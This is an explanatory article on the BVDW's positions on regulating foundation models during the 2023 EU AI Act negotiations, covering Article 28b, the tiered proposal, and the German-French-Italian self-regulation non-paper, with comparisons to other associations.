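# The BVDW and the regulation of foundation models in the 2023 AI Act negotiations

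## Who is the BVDW, and what was in dispute in 2023?

The Bundesverband Digitale Wirtschaft (BVDW), or German Association for the Digital Economy, is a Berlin trade association for companies with digital business models. In 2023 it was one of many industry bodies with an interest in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, whose final wording the EU institutions were then negotiating. One of the hardest points was how to treat foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which a developer trains on broad data and other companies then adapt to many tasks. The question was whether the developer should have legal duties of its own, whatever people later do with the model, or whether the law should bind only the companies that put the model to a risky use.

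### An association with its roots in online advertising

BVDW's *The creators of the future*, an online profile, describes the association as the advocate of companies that run digital business models or create value with digital technology. That constituency is very broad, but the association's roots are in interactive marketing, which a BVDW profile from the early 2010s put first among its fields. Most of its committees still deal with some branch of advertising: search, e-mail, affiliate marketing, automated ad trading, retail media. It owns the brand of DMEXCO, a digital marketing trade fair, according to DMEXCO's *Bundesverband Digitale Wirtschaft (BVDW) e. V*, and it represents the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the online advertising industry's international body, in Germany.

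The BVDW is a mid-sized association. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists 576 members in March 2024, all but six of them organisations. (The BVDW's own figure of 650 includes partners.) The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists 813 members in June 2026, but 251 of these were individuals, and the number of organisations had fallen to 562. For 2023 the association reported lobbying costs of between €180,000 and €190,000 and the equivalent of 3.5 full-time staff. Besides the AI Act, those staff had to follow data protection reform, the EU Data Act and new rules on political advertising.

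Agencies made up 40 per cent of the BVDW's membership at the end of 2023 and technology companies 23 per cent, according to its review of the year (BVDW, 2024). Consultancies accounted for 8 per cent, platforms for 7, ad sales houses for 5, publishers and online retailers for 2 each, and advertisers for 1. We can fairly safely infer that most of these companies would use foundation models rather than build them. Training a large model takes money and computing power that a digital agency does not have, and agencies, consultancies, sales houses, publishers, retailers and advertisers together made up 58 per cent of the membership. The association's AI department, which it restructured in February 2023, also stated that its focus was the profitable and responsible *use* of AI.

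The figure for the technology segment isn't broken down, so it could include some companies that train their own models. Employees of Google and Microsoft Advertising also helped lead the AI department's working groups, and a Meta employee helped to chair the metaverse department. Google and Meta were building foundation models in 2023, and Microsoft was the main investor in OpenAI. A YouTube manager now sits on the board, but he joined it in January 2025, after the negotiations had ended. Membership shares are a poor guide to influence, so the segment figures can't show whose interests would prevail if users and developers disagreed.

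Three other German associations that worked on the same law are easily confused with the BVDW. Bitkom, which is much larger, represents the IT and telecommunications industry. It reported more than 2,200 direct members in June 2023, including half the companies in the DAX 40 share index (Bitkom, 2023). The association eco represents the internet industry, especially network operators, data centres and hosting companies. The KI Bundesverband represents companies whose main business is AI, many of them start-ups that develop it.

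### A law about uses meets a model without one

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 as a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It banned a few practices. It allowed "high-risk" uses, such as certain systems for hiring staff or running critical infrastructure, only if the systems met strict requirements for data quality, documentation, accuracy and security and underwent a conformity assessment before reaching the market. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it required that people be told they were dealing with a machine. It imposed no new duties on most remaining uses. AI in digital marketing generally fell near the bottom of this scale, and BVDW (2021) agreed with that placement.

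This design depends on the system's "intended purpose". According to the law firm commentary CMS's *AI Act*, this is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The test works well for a program that ranks job applicants. Its purpose is hiring, which is on the high-risk list, so the company selling the program has to meet the requirements.

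Now suppose the company built its program on somebody else's language model. The model's developer didn't intend it for hiring or any other particular use; people also use it to write advertising copy and summarise contracts. So the developer has no high-risk purpose and few duties, while the company has to answer for training data it has never seen and behaviour it can't change at the source. Treating every general model as high-risk because somebody might use it that way would address this, but it would also impose the full set of requirements on a model whose customers mostly use it to write product descriptions.

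The Commission's 2021 proposal barely addressed the problem. The Commission asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that depended on them, and it did so in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles of an EU law.

### Three texts, three answers

The Council, in which the member governments sit, adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It introduced the category of a "general purpose AI system" and extended the high-risk requirements to such systems if they could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Commission would decide later, in an implementing act, exactly how the requirements would apply. Providers were exempt if, in good faith, they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. The Council had therefore accepted that the upstream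 company should have some duties, but it still based them on the system's possible uses.

Parliament went much further. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments kept the basic approach of the Commission's proposal, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) pointed out, but added further duties. The law firm blog Inside Privacy considered those for foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the Commission and Council drafts.

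| Text | What it addressed | Duties for the developer of a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI systems, according to their intended purpose | None of its own; a recital on cooperation |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose AI systems that could serve high-risk uses | High-risk requirements, in a form for the Commission to settle later |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation models, whatever their use | A separate list of duties, due before release |

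The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which contains the full amendments, defines a foundation model by three features: training "on broad data at scale", a design for generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Simpler models for a limited set of applications fall outside the definition. Parliament argued in the recitals that downstream companies lack control over a foundation model's development, which leaves them in a weak position towards its developer, and that the new duties should bring about "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". The value chain is the sequence of companies from the model's developer to the business that uses the finished application. The BVDW would also ask for fair sharing along the value chain that October. Parliament added that the new duties did not make foundation models high-risk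 systems.

### What Article 28b required

A new Article 28b set out the duties. A provider had to meet them before releasing a foundation model, whether the model was standalone, built into a product, offered as an online service or open source. Parliament exempted many other open-source AI components from the law, but explicitly not foundation models.

The provider first had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to do this before and throughout development, using suitable methods such as consulting outside experts, and to document any risks it could not remove. A hiring tool has a fairly narrow range of foreseeable harms, but the developer of a general model would have had to consider far more uses, most of them by other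 companies. The words "reasonably foreseeable" were the main limit on that task.

The provider could train only on datasets that had gone through appropriate governance measures. In particular, it had to check the sources for suitability and bias, and take steps against any bias it found.

The model also had to maintain "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout its lifetime. Article 28b called for model evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing, all measured against the state of the art, but it set no numerical levels. This was a weakness, and Parliament acknowledged in a recital that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for third-party audits were still under development, so for the time being much would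 depend on developers' internal tests.

The energy duty required providers to apply technical standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste, but only once such standards existed. Providers also had to build their models so that the models' energy and resource consumption could be measured and logged.

Documentation was the most useful item for companies further down the chain. The provider had to draw up extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions so that "downstream providers" could meet their own obligations, and had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. However, the obligations Article 28b lists here apply to companies that provide high-risk systems or become providers of one by altering an existing system. An agency that builds an applicant-screening tool for a client would have had a clear claim to the documentation,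 but one that only drafts campaign slogans with a chatbot is a user, and the clause was not written for users. Since most marketing uses are low-risk, the direct benefit to a typical BVDW member was probably smaller than the general idea of fair sharing suggests.

Finally, the provider had to register the model in a public EU database and run a quality management system to ensure and document compliance. Parliament left companies some room to experiment with how they set up that system.

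Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, brought three more duties:

- Disclosure: people had to learn that they were interacting with an AI system.
- Illegal content: the provider had to train the model, and where applicable design it, with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, without prejudice to freedom of expression.
- Copyright: the provider had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its use of copyrighted training data.

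These extra duties applied to the developers of the underlying models and to companies that "specialise a foundation model into a generative AI system". Article 28b did not define how much adaptation counted as specialising. The provision was arguably the article's most awkward for the BVDW's members, because an agency that tuned a model on a client's past campaigns and sold the result as a copywriting tool might well have qualified. It would then have had to provide a copyright summary for a model it had mostly not trained.

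The neighbouring provisions also both burdened and helped companies that built on other firms' systems. Under Parliament's Article 28, a company that made a general-purpose system high-risk by substantially modifying it became its provider, with all the duties that follow. The original provider then had to hand over documentation and give technical access or other help, as did the developer of a foundation model built directly into a high-risk system. A further article protected start-ups and small and medium-sized firms against unfair take-it-or-leave-it contract terms, such as a clause excluding a large supplier's liability for its own gross negligence. That protection, too, covered only supplies for high-risk systems.

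### How the institutions settle their differences

The June vote set Parliament's negotiating position but did not make any of this law. There were now three versions of the AI Act to reconcile (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). The EU does this in trilogues, closed meetings between representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament's team is led by its rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file, who for the AI Act were Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the member states, and the Commission defends its proposal and helps broker compromises. Between the political meetings, staff work through the text, usually in a table that sets the three versions side by side, with a fourth column for the agreed wording.

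A deal between the negotiators is only provisional. Parliament has to approve it in plenary, and the Council normally has to approve it by a qualified majority of at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A few large countries can therefore cause a presidency serious trouble, even late in the process. Trade associations don't take part in the negotiations. They can write to the negotiators, publish appeals and lobby their own governments, often without knowing the current text.

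The first trilogue on the AI Act took place on 14 June 2023, the day of Parliament's vote. Lawmakers hoped to finish by the end of the year, ahead of the European elections in June 2024.

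## What did the BVDW ask for?

The BVDW set out a detailed position on the AI Act on 6 August 2021, the last day of the Commission's public consultation and almost two years before the trilogues began. It would have preferred the Commission to drop the idea of a single general AI law, at least for the time being, and it did not ask for duties on model developers. By October 2023 it was urging the negotiators to finish the law quickly and to divide the duties fairly along the whole value chain.

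### August 2021: too early and too broad

In its submission, the BVDW supported the Commission's aim of safe and lawful AI and, in principle, the sorting of systems by risk. But it considered a comprehensive law premature while the science and the markets were still developing, and it doubted that companies could put such a law into practice. It wanted the EU to extend the existing rules for individual sectors. In healthcare, for example, sectoral rules could spell out how general data protection law applies to medical AI. It also wanted incentives to take priority over bans.

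One of the BVDW's four headline demands was to regulate effects instead of technology ("Auswirkungsregulierung statt Technikregulierung"). It argued that the risks of AI come from how and where people use it, so a law that treats AI as a single technology will catch many harmless uses. Its example was smart meters, which measure a household's energy consumption and help to reduce it. The BVDW feared that they would count as high-risk because they belong to critical infrastructure. This wasn't a very good example, because the Commission's list covered only AI used as a safety component in running the supply networks, and an app that helps people save electricity probably isn't one.

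The other three demands were clearer definitions, less paperwork and faster work on technical specifications. The BVDW complained that the definition of AI would cover nearly any software that uses statistics, although the typical dangers came mainly from self-learning systems. It also objected that nobody could tell what an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity meant. Parliament later used almost the same words for foundation models in Article 28b, so the objection would have applied there too.

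The submission does not mention foundation models (researchers at Stanford introduced the term later that month), but two of its points on paperwork are relevant to them.

The BVDW asked the Commission to consider software that a company produces as a base system and then adapts for different customers. If the adaptation changes neither the basic architecture nor the purpose, it argued, the company should not have to meet the same obligations again. For example, a firm that sold a tool for sorting customer e-mails to an insurer, and then to a bank with different categories and a different logo, would do the paperwork only once. The request resembles the later debate about foundation models, but the exception would not cover a company that turns a general language model into a hiring tool, because that gives the model a new purpose. The BVDW also addressed only repeated obligations, and did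 not discuss how two companies should divide them.

In the other passage, the BVDW asked that the law focus on the finished AI system and not impose its principles during training and testing, when it said companies need a safe environment in which to make mistakes. It also argued that, because AI components have many possible uses, stricter documentation of data quality and robustness should not apply in advance to the development of an algorithm. It wanted companies to document a system afterwards, according to its actual use and likely effects. This is nearly the opposite of what Parliament would require of foundation models in 2023.

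### May 2023: a framework that can be adjusted

The BVDW's next clear statement came after two Parliament committees adopted a compromise text on 11 May 2023, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions (Advertising Information Group, 2023). The BVDW's president, Dirk Freytag, called the agreement an important milestone (DMEXCO, *Is the AI Act on the homestretch in Europe?*, 2023). He said the more than 3,300 requests for amendments showed how disruptive AI was and that "legislation is being outpaced by reality".

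The number of amendments Freytag cites is weak evidence for his point. Members of Parliament tabled them in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and they would have had plenty to argue about in any law of this size. But the committees did have to add rules for a kind of product that the Commission had barely considered two years earlier, which is better evidence.

Freytag accepted that AI needed legal rules but did not want them to be fragmented or to dictate how the technology developed. He asked for an overarching framework that would allow assessment sector by sector and that lawmakers could adjust. This was a change from 2021, when the BVDW had wanted sectoral rules instead of a general law. The new request was more realistic by then, because the Council had already adopted its position on a general law and Parliament was about to adopt its own.

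The reported comments don't deal with foundation models specifically. DMEXCO also quoted Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, who complained that large foreign corporations could afford lawyers to handle documentation and risk assessments while start-ups could not. The article does not attribute this view to the BVDW. His complaint points to a difficulty with moving duties up the value chain, because some of the companies at the top are also small.

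### October 2023: the joint appeal

In autumn 2023, the BVDW made a joint appeal on foundation models with the BVMW, an association of small and medium-sized businesses. According to *Einigung im AI-Act*, a report in the business magazine Berlinboxx on 4 October 2023, the two associations strongly urged the trilogue negotiators to agree on rules for foundation models and large language models before the European election in June 2024.

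The associations' main substantive condition was that the law should not shift responsibility one-sidedly onto companies further down the value chain. Germany's digital economy consists largely of medium-sized firms, and the associations argued that many of these could not cope with this burden. They also asked for rules that let small and medium-sized companies innovate without much bureaucracy while protecting fundamental rights. After the agreement, they wanted an evaluation because AI was changing quickly.

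Much of the appeal was about timing. The associations warned that a failure of the talks would cause great uncertainty and make developing or using AI unattractive for many smaller companies. Christoph Ahlhaus, who chaired the BVMW's management, said that years without clear rules could deter companies from lasting investment. Freytag argued that Europe could offer the world a blueprint for regulating the use of AI, but would benefit economically only if AI spread through the wider economy. For that, he said, the duties had to be shared fairly along the entire value chain.

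The economic argument is plausible. If an agency has to answer for a model it can't inspect, it may decide the product isn't worth the risk, and the developer loses a customer too. Putting every duty on the developer could have a similar result, since it might raise its prices, forbid risky uses in its terms or keep the model out of Europe. So there is a case for giving each duty to the company that can carry it out most cheaply, which is one reasonable reading of "fairly". But the associations did not define the word. In Berlinboxx's report of the appeal, they did not endorse Article 28b, name any duty a developer should have or mention codes of conduct as an alternative.

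Other associations made more specific requests than the BVDW. In July, Bitkom (2023) asked lawmakers to focus on cooperation within the value chain "instead of creating requirements" for certain AI systems without an intended purpose. Bitkom thus used the idea of the value chain to argue against requirements for general systems, whereas the BVDW's appeal differed in that Freytag spoke of duties ("Pflichten") and wanted them spread along the chain. On 24 October the film industry body SPIO wrote to the German economics ministry about a single issue, transparency over AI providers' use of intellectual property (*Stellungnahme zu den im Rahmen des AI Act diskutierten Transparenzregelungen*, 2023).

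In its own account of 2023, the BVDW counted more than 20 publications on digital policy, with the AI Act among their subjects, but reported that its political work had dealt mainly with data protection and the use of data. Its AI department published seven theses on AI and set up a working group called "Lab Value Chain". The department was interested in how AI changes the digital economy's value chain, which is mostly a business question and only partly one about legal duties, so the group's name is a little misleading in this context.

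### A job-advertising tool on a licensed model

The division of duties mattered a great deal for at least one of the BVDW members' uses of AI, job advertising. In 2021 the BVDW warned that the high-risk category for employment might cover job-advertising campaigns, with serious consequences for German advertisers and publishers in the recruitment business. This warning was, if anything, too cautious, because the Commission's list expressly included systems for recruiting people, "notably for advertising vacancies".

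Suppose an agency with 30 employees licenses a large language model and builds a recruitment tool on it. An employer enters a vacancy, and the tool writes several versions of the advertisement and selects an audience for each. The agency sells the tool under its own name, so the agency is the provider of a recruitment system. Under Parliament's text, the tool would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, but it could well meet that test because it can hide jobs from women or older people.

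Before the launch, the agency tests the tool on 1,000 nursing vacancies and 1,000 software vacancies. The tool shows most of the nursing jobs to women and most of the software jobs to men, although no employer asked for this. The agency can check whether the cause is its own instructions to the model or the click data from its earlier campaigns, but the cause could also be the developer's training text or fine-tuning, which the agency can't examine.

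| What the agency needs to know | Who has the information | If the developer has no duties | If Article 28b applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the training text came from and how the developer dealt with bias in it | Developer | The agency asks, and the developer may refuse | The developer must check its sources for bias before release and give the agency documentation |
| How the model did in tests before release, and its known weaknesses | Developer | The agency tests the model from outside | The developer must test the model, involve independent experts and document the risks it could not remove |
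| Whether a new version of the model behaves differently | Developer | The agency repeats its tests and hopes to notice | The developer must maintain appropriate performance throughout the model's lifetime |
| Which people the tool selects for which jobs | Agency | The agency tests and corrects the tool | The same |
| What the employer asked for and who approved the campaign | Agency | The agency keeps the records | The same |

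If the developer has no duties, the agency must still meet all the high-risk requirements, which also include risk management and human oversight. It could try to get the missing information by contract, but a firm of 30 people has little bargaining power against a large model developer. Otherwise it can change its instructions to the model, stop using the model to choose the audience, or give up the product. The Commission's 2021 proposal reserved its highest fines, up to €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, for banned practices and breaches of the data requirements, and data is what the agency knows least about.

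Article 28b would have helped with the first three rows. The agency could see from the developer's documentation whether the developer had looked for gender bias in job descriptions, and what it had found. That would narrow down the cause and save some testing. The documentation would not make the tool lawful, because even a thorough test of the model cannot show how it behaves when combined with this agency's click data. The agency would remain responsible for the last two rows and for the conformity assessment.

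In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief published after the law was in force, companies dealing with high-risk systems reported extra difficulty in getting the information they needed for compliance, particularly when they worked with open-source models. Their reports support the BVDW's general complaint, but also suggest that a legal duty to supply documents doesn't guarantee that the documents will be useful.

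### Effects, technology and duties for developers

The BVDW demanded that the law regulate effects and not technology, but it also asked for duties along the entire value chain, including for developers of general models. These two demands may be inconsistent.

The best argument that the BVDW was consistent uses the example of the job-advertising tool. The harm is that some people never see a job, and the agency can't reliably prevent this without information from the developer. Requiring the developer to supply that information therefore helps regulate the effects of AI, even though the developer never advertises a job. In October 2023, Freytag still spoke of regulating the *use* of AI. The BVDW also raised the worry about fast-changing technology in all three statements. In 2021 it was a reason to wait, in May 2023 a reason for an adjustable framework, and in October a reason for a later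 evaluation. The BVDW had also always complained about burdens that smaller companies could not bear.

There is also a strong case that the BVDW changed its position. In 2021 it stated a general preference for regulating effects, and it specifically opposed rules for the training and testing phases. It also opposed advance documentation of data quality because AI components have many uses. Parliament concluded from the same fact that the developers of such components needed duties before release. The BVDW also changed its view on whether there should be a general law at all. It first called such a law premature and later warned of the damage if the talks failed. Tactics may explain this change, since the sectoral alternative had no realistic chance by 2023.

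How much the two positions on developers conflict depends on which duties the BVDW had in mind. A duty to give existing test results to a customer who builds a hiring tool would fit the 2021 submission quite well. The full list of duties in Article 28b would not, because it applied to every foundation model before release and covered training data. The October appeal is compatible with either set of duties, so it doesn't show that the BVDW had adopted Parliament's approach.

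The interests of the BVDW's members probably explain its record better than any principle does. In 2021 the BVDW was thinking of companies that developed and adapted their own software, which rules on training and testing would have burdened directly. Two years later, many of the same companies were building on models from a few large developers and risked being held responsible for training and testing they had not done. It was reasonable for a trade association to oppose the burden in the first situation and ask to share it in the second. This explanation is an inference from the membership and the dates, not a reason the BVDW gave.

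## Did the BVDW support self-regulation and the three-country non-paper?

We found no evidence that the BVDW supported either. Germany, France and Italy circulated their non-paper, an informal position paper, in November 2023. It called for codes of conduct for foundation models instead of detailed legal duties. Web searches turn up no BVDW statement from that November or December that supports or opposes the non-paper or expresses a view on such codes. The searches could have missed something, such as a press release in the association's own archive or a letter to a ministry, so we can't conclude that the BVDW never took a position, nor can we treat its apparent silence as support.

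The BVDW also did not sign two joint letters that industry associations published in those weeks. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), dated 23 November, has 33 signatories, and the German ones are Bitkom and the electrical industry association ZVEI. Six associations, including eco, signed the letter in DOT Europe's *AI Act: Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) four days later. The missing signatures are weak evidence of disagreement, because we don't know whether anyone asked the BVDW to sign.

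### The tiered proposal and the walkout

After the trilogue of 24 October, a compromise seemed close. Parliament was ready to drop its plan for uniform duties on all foundation models and reserve the strictest duties for the most powerful ones. Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft on 5 November. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe the draft's two tiers. Every provider of a foundation model would have to document the model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing obligations.

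The draft had a separate rule for general-purpose AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model. A provider that licensed such a system to a company that used it for a high-risk purpose had to specify the possible high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed to comply with the law. An agency that licensed a system for job advertising would have benefited from this rule even if the underlying model was not in the top tier.

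The negotiators hadn't agreed on which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to define the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself. One possible criterion was the amount of computation used in training. At a press briefing on 7 December, the law professor Philipp Hacker said the Spanish presidency had first envisaged a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Science Media Center, *AI Act – aktueller Stand und Ausblick*, 2023). He thought this would probably miss GPT-4 and Gemini, which were then among the best models.

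The compromise collapsed within a week. France and Germany led the opposition, with support from Italy. On Friday 10 November, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023). DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) gives the same date for the breakdown. Kohn and van Neerven write that the governments objected a day earlier, in a Council working group, and attribute the change of course to pressure from national AI companies. They say Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral feared a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors.

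Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he had put the law's chances at between 0 and 10 per cent as he left the room. By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50 per cent, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. His earlier pessimism was understandable because the three countries have almost half of the EU's population and needed only one more member state to reach the minimum of four for a blocking minority in the Council.

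### What the non-paper proposed

Table.Media reported the three governments' agreement on 20 November, and Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces the text. The governments argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in the applications. They distinguished foundation models from general-purpose AI systems and considered rules for the systems more consistent with a risk-based approach. They also wanted to spare companies unnecessary administrative work and help European developers compete.

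For the models, they rejected both "untested norms" and the two-tier approach. What they proposed instead, "in the meantime", was mandatory self-regulation, which would work as follows:

1. Developers would follow codes of conduct. These could draw on the principles of the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries had just agreed a voluntary code for advanced AI, and on the draft AI Act's own article on codes of conduct.
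2. Each developer would publish a model card, a description of the model's functioning, capabilities and limits, for every foundation model. This was the mandatory element. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
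3. An AI governance body could help to develop guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public.
4. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up a system of sanctions, but only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

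The self-regulation would have been mandatory in that every developer would have had to publish a model card. But a developer that published a useless one would initially have risked little more than bad publicity. The governments did not specify who would write the codes, how long the observation period would last or whether the governance body could demand documents from a developer. Any later sanctions would have concerned transparency, so a developer that disclosed poor security might never have been sanctioned.

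### The non-paper and the October appeal

The BVDW and the BVMW made their joint appeal before the Spanish draft or the non-paper existed, so it wasn't a comment on either, but it can still be compared with the governments' proposal.

| Point | BVDW and BVMW, October | Three governments, November |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Agreement before the European election | Support for the search for a compromise, but no deadline |
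| Innovation | Little bureaucracy for small and medium-sized companies | Less administrative work, more room for European developers |
| What to regulate | The use of AI, but also foundation models | Applications; only codes and model cards for foundation models |
| Duties along the value chain | A fair distribution, with no one-sided burden downstream | Information from developers, but no detailed statutory duties for them |
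| Sanctions for developers | Not addressed | None at first |
| Later review | An evaluation after the agreement | An observation period before any sanctions |

The two documents are closest on innovation and the focus on use. The governments' main argument is very similar to the BVDW's 2021 demand to regulate effects instead of technology. The documents agree less on speed than it seems. The BVDW had warned against a failure of the talks. The governments welcomed Spain's efforts, but their proposal became public little more than two weeks before the last scheduled trilogue, and Table.Media reported that it met with rejection in Parliament.

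The BVDW and the non-paper differed most on who should carry the duties. Under the non-paper, the 30-person agency that builds a job-advertising tool on a licensed model would have received a model card, perhaps with the results of a bias study, and could have reported a developer that supplied a bad card. This would have helped the agency, and the governments explicitly wanted information to flow along the value chain. If the BVDW meant only that developers should share what they know, the non-paper met much of its demand.

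But the agency would still have had to meet the binding requirements for a high-risk system or face fines. A developer whose model card left out a known bias would have faced no fine at first, and the agency would have had to deal with the consequences in its own product. This is hard to reconcile with Freytag's call for a fair distribution of duties. The appeal also called for an agreement on regulating foundation models, while the governments wanted to keep most of that regulation out of the law. On balance, the non-paper fits the appeal poorly on the point the BVDW stressed most, though this conclusion comes from comparing the two texts and is not a view the BVDW expressed.

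### The 2024 ethics guide

The BVDW did later publish guidance on voluntary measures. Its 2024 guide, *Verantwortungsvolle KI für die Digitale Wirtschaft*, has contributors from Google, Deutsche Telekom and the agency group Serviceplan, among others. It sets out six principles: fairness, transparency, explainability, data protection, security and robustness. Companies can use its checklists to ask, for example, whether they test their models for bias or check contracts with outside suppliers for ethical standards. The examples include Deutsche Telekom, which made its AI guidelines part of its supplier code, and IBM, which gave up its facial recognition business.

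So some BVDW members support companies setting rules for themselves, but this doesn't mean they wanted such rules to replace legal duties for model developers. The guide describes its principles as binding guidelines and "not only" as voluntary commitments, and cites the AI Act as a concrete example of a binding framework. It also places responsibility on everyone along the AI development chain, including developers and policymakers. An association's guide can't bind anyone by itself, and this one appeared after the negotiations were over. It is therefore poor evidence of what the BVDW thought in November 2023, though it suggests the association didn't favor pure self-regulation.

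### What other associations wanted

Bitkom clearly supported the non-paper. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release of 23 November, Bitkom's president Ralf Wintergerst called the tiered approach a mistake because a model's size is not a measure of its risk. He also argued that a developer can't foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications that others build. Unlike the BVDW in October, he wanted lawmakers to put thoroughness before speed.

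The 33 signatories of DigitalEurope's statement, Bitkom among them, supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. They also wanted companies to be able to allocate responsibilities among themselves, but this would barely help a small agency with no bargaining power. The main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had already written to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers, as Table.Media reported on 17 November.

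The KI Bundesverband, whose members include both developers and users of models, was more divided. Writing as the German AI Association (2023) on 30 November, it agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on high-risk applications, and it criticised sorting models into tiers by computing power. But it also wanted clearly defined minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of model developers. It argued that the companies using these models are more numerous and often small, and that without good documentation they face a liability risk they can't manage. Some would then not use the technology, while others would turn to the developers rich enough to promise customers protection against legal claims, which would strengthen the largest firms.

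The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's 79 chambers of industry and commerce, published its paper (DIHK 2023) on 15 November, before the press reported the non-paper. It called for a quick agreement and a moderate approach that would neither release developers from all responsibility nor overregulate them. It considered much of Parliament's Article 28b unrealistic and thought the two-tier approach was not yet fully developed, partly because developers might build weaker models to avoid the stricter rules. Even so, it insisted on reliable, binding rules and did not want the G7 code to replace transparency requirements for foundation models.

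In September, eco (2023) recommended codes of conduct as a flexible alternative to state regulation "in some areas", but did not specifically propose them as a substitute for duties on foundation models. In the letter it signed in November, eco asked for a co-regulatory process, in which companies and outside experts would help shape the rules. It also asked for a formal mechanism in the AI Act for developers to share information about a model's capabilities and limits with the companies that deploy it.

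DIHK and the KI Bundesverband came closest to the BVDW's October appeal, since both worried about small companies further down the chain. Their papers show that an association could dislike the tiers, prefer to regulate applications and still want binding duties for developers. The BVDW's general preference for regulating use is therefore not enough to show whether it would have backed the non-paper.

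### Was self-regulation a good idea?

The best reason for self-regulation was that nobody yet knew how to test foundation models well, as Parliament had admitted in its amendments. A law that fixed the wrong tests in 2023 might have forced developers to run them for years, whereas they could revise a code of conduct much faster. Developers also can't foresee how a model will behave for every customer, because they can't test it with each customer's data, such as the job-advertising agency's click data.

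These are good arguments for keeping technical detail out of the law, but weaker ones for having no enforceable duty. The law can require a developer to document its model and leave the form of the documentation to a code. The Commission proposed roughly this on 19 November, according to Kohn and van Neerven. Its compromise text renamed foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and required all their providers to produce model cards. It also added monitoring duties for models with systemic risk. Non-binding codes of practice would help companies comply. The final law also uses codes of practice for this purpose.

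Table.Media reported on 30 November that the German data protection authorities had called for the AI Act to regulate foundation models rather than leave them to self-regulation. The governments could reply that EU data protection law would still apply to developers, and the non-paper did present the AI Act as an addition to that law. But data protection law only addresses the misuse of personal data, not models that give dangerous instructions or perform badly for other reasons.

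Hacker objected that companies can leave a voluntary code when they lose interest, as Elon Musk's Twitter had done. This applies only partly to the non-paper, which would have made model cards mandatory, but with no penalty for an unspecified time. Jascha Bareis, in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), went further, describing the proposal as lofty principles without any external check or sanctions. That is too harsh, given the governance body and the possibility of later sanctions, but Bareis was right that both were weak.

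Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke at the same briefing as Hacker, compared a foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, where it makes more sense to clean the spring than to make every household install a filter. If a bias is already in the model, hundreds of agencies will have to look for it separately. Wachter accepted that both the model and its downstream uses need rules, so her objection isn't really met by the answer supporters of the non-paper would give, that many risks enter further downstream, as with the agency's click data.

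The remaining issue is the cost to European developers. Hacker cited a study by the Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that complying with Parliament's proposal would add about 1 per cent to the cost of developing a top model, or about €600,000 for a model that costs €60 million. The share would probably be higher for a cheaper model, because some of the work costs the same whatever the model's size. This was a reasonable argument for lighter duties on smaller developers. But DigitalEurope's statement cited a cost of well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees to put a single AI product on the market. The signatories used that figure to argue for less regulation, but it is at least as good an argument for making model developers do the part of the work that only they can do.

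## How did the final rules compare with the BVDW's demands, and how did it respond?

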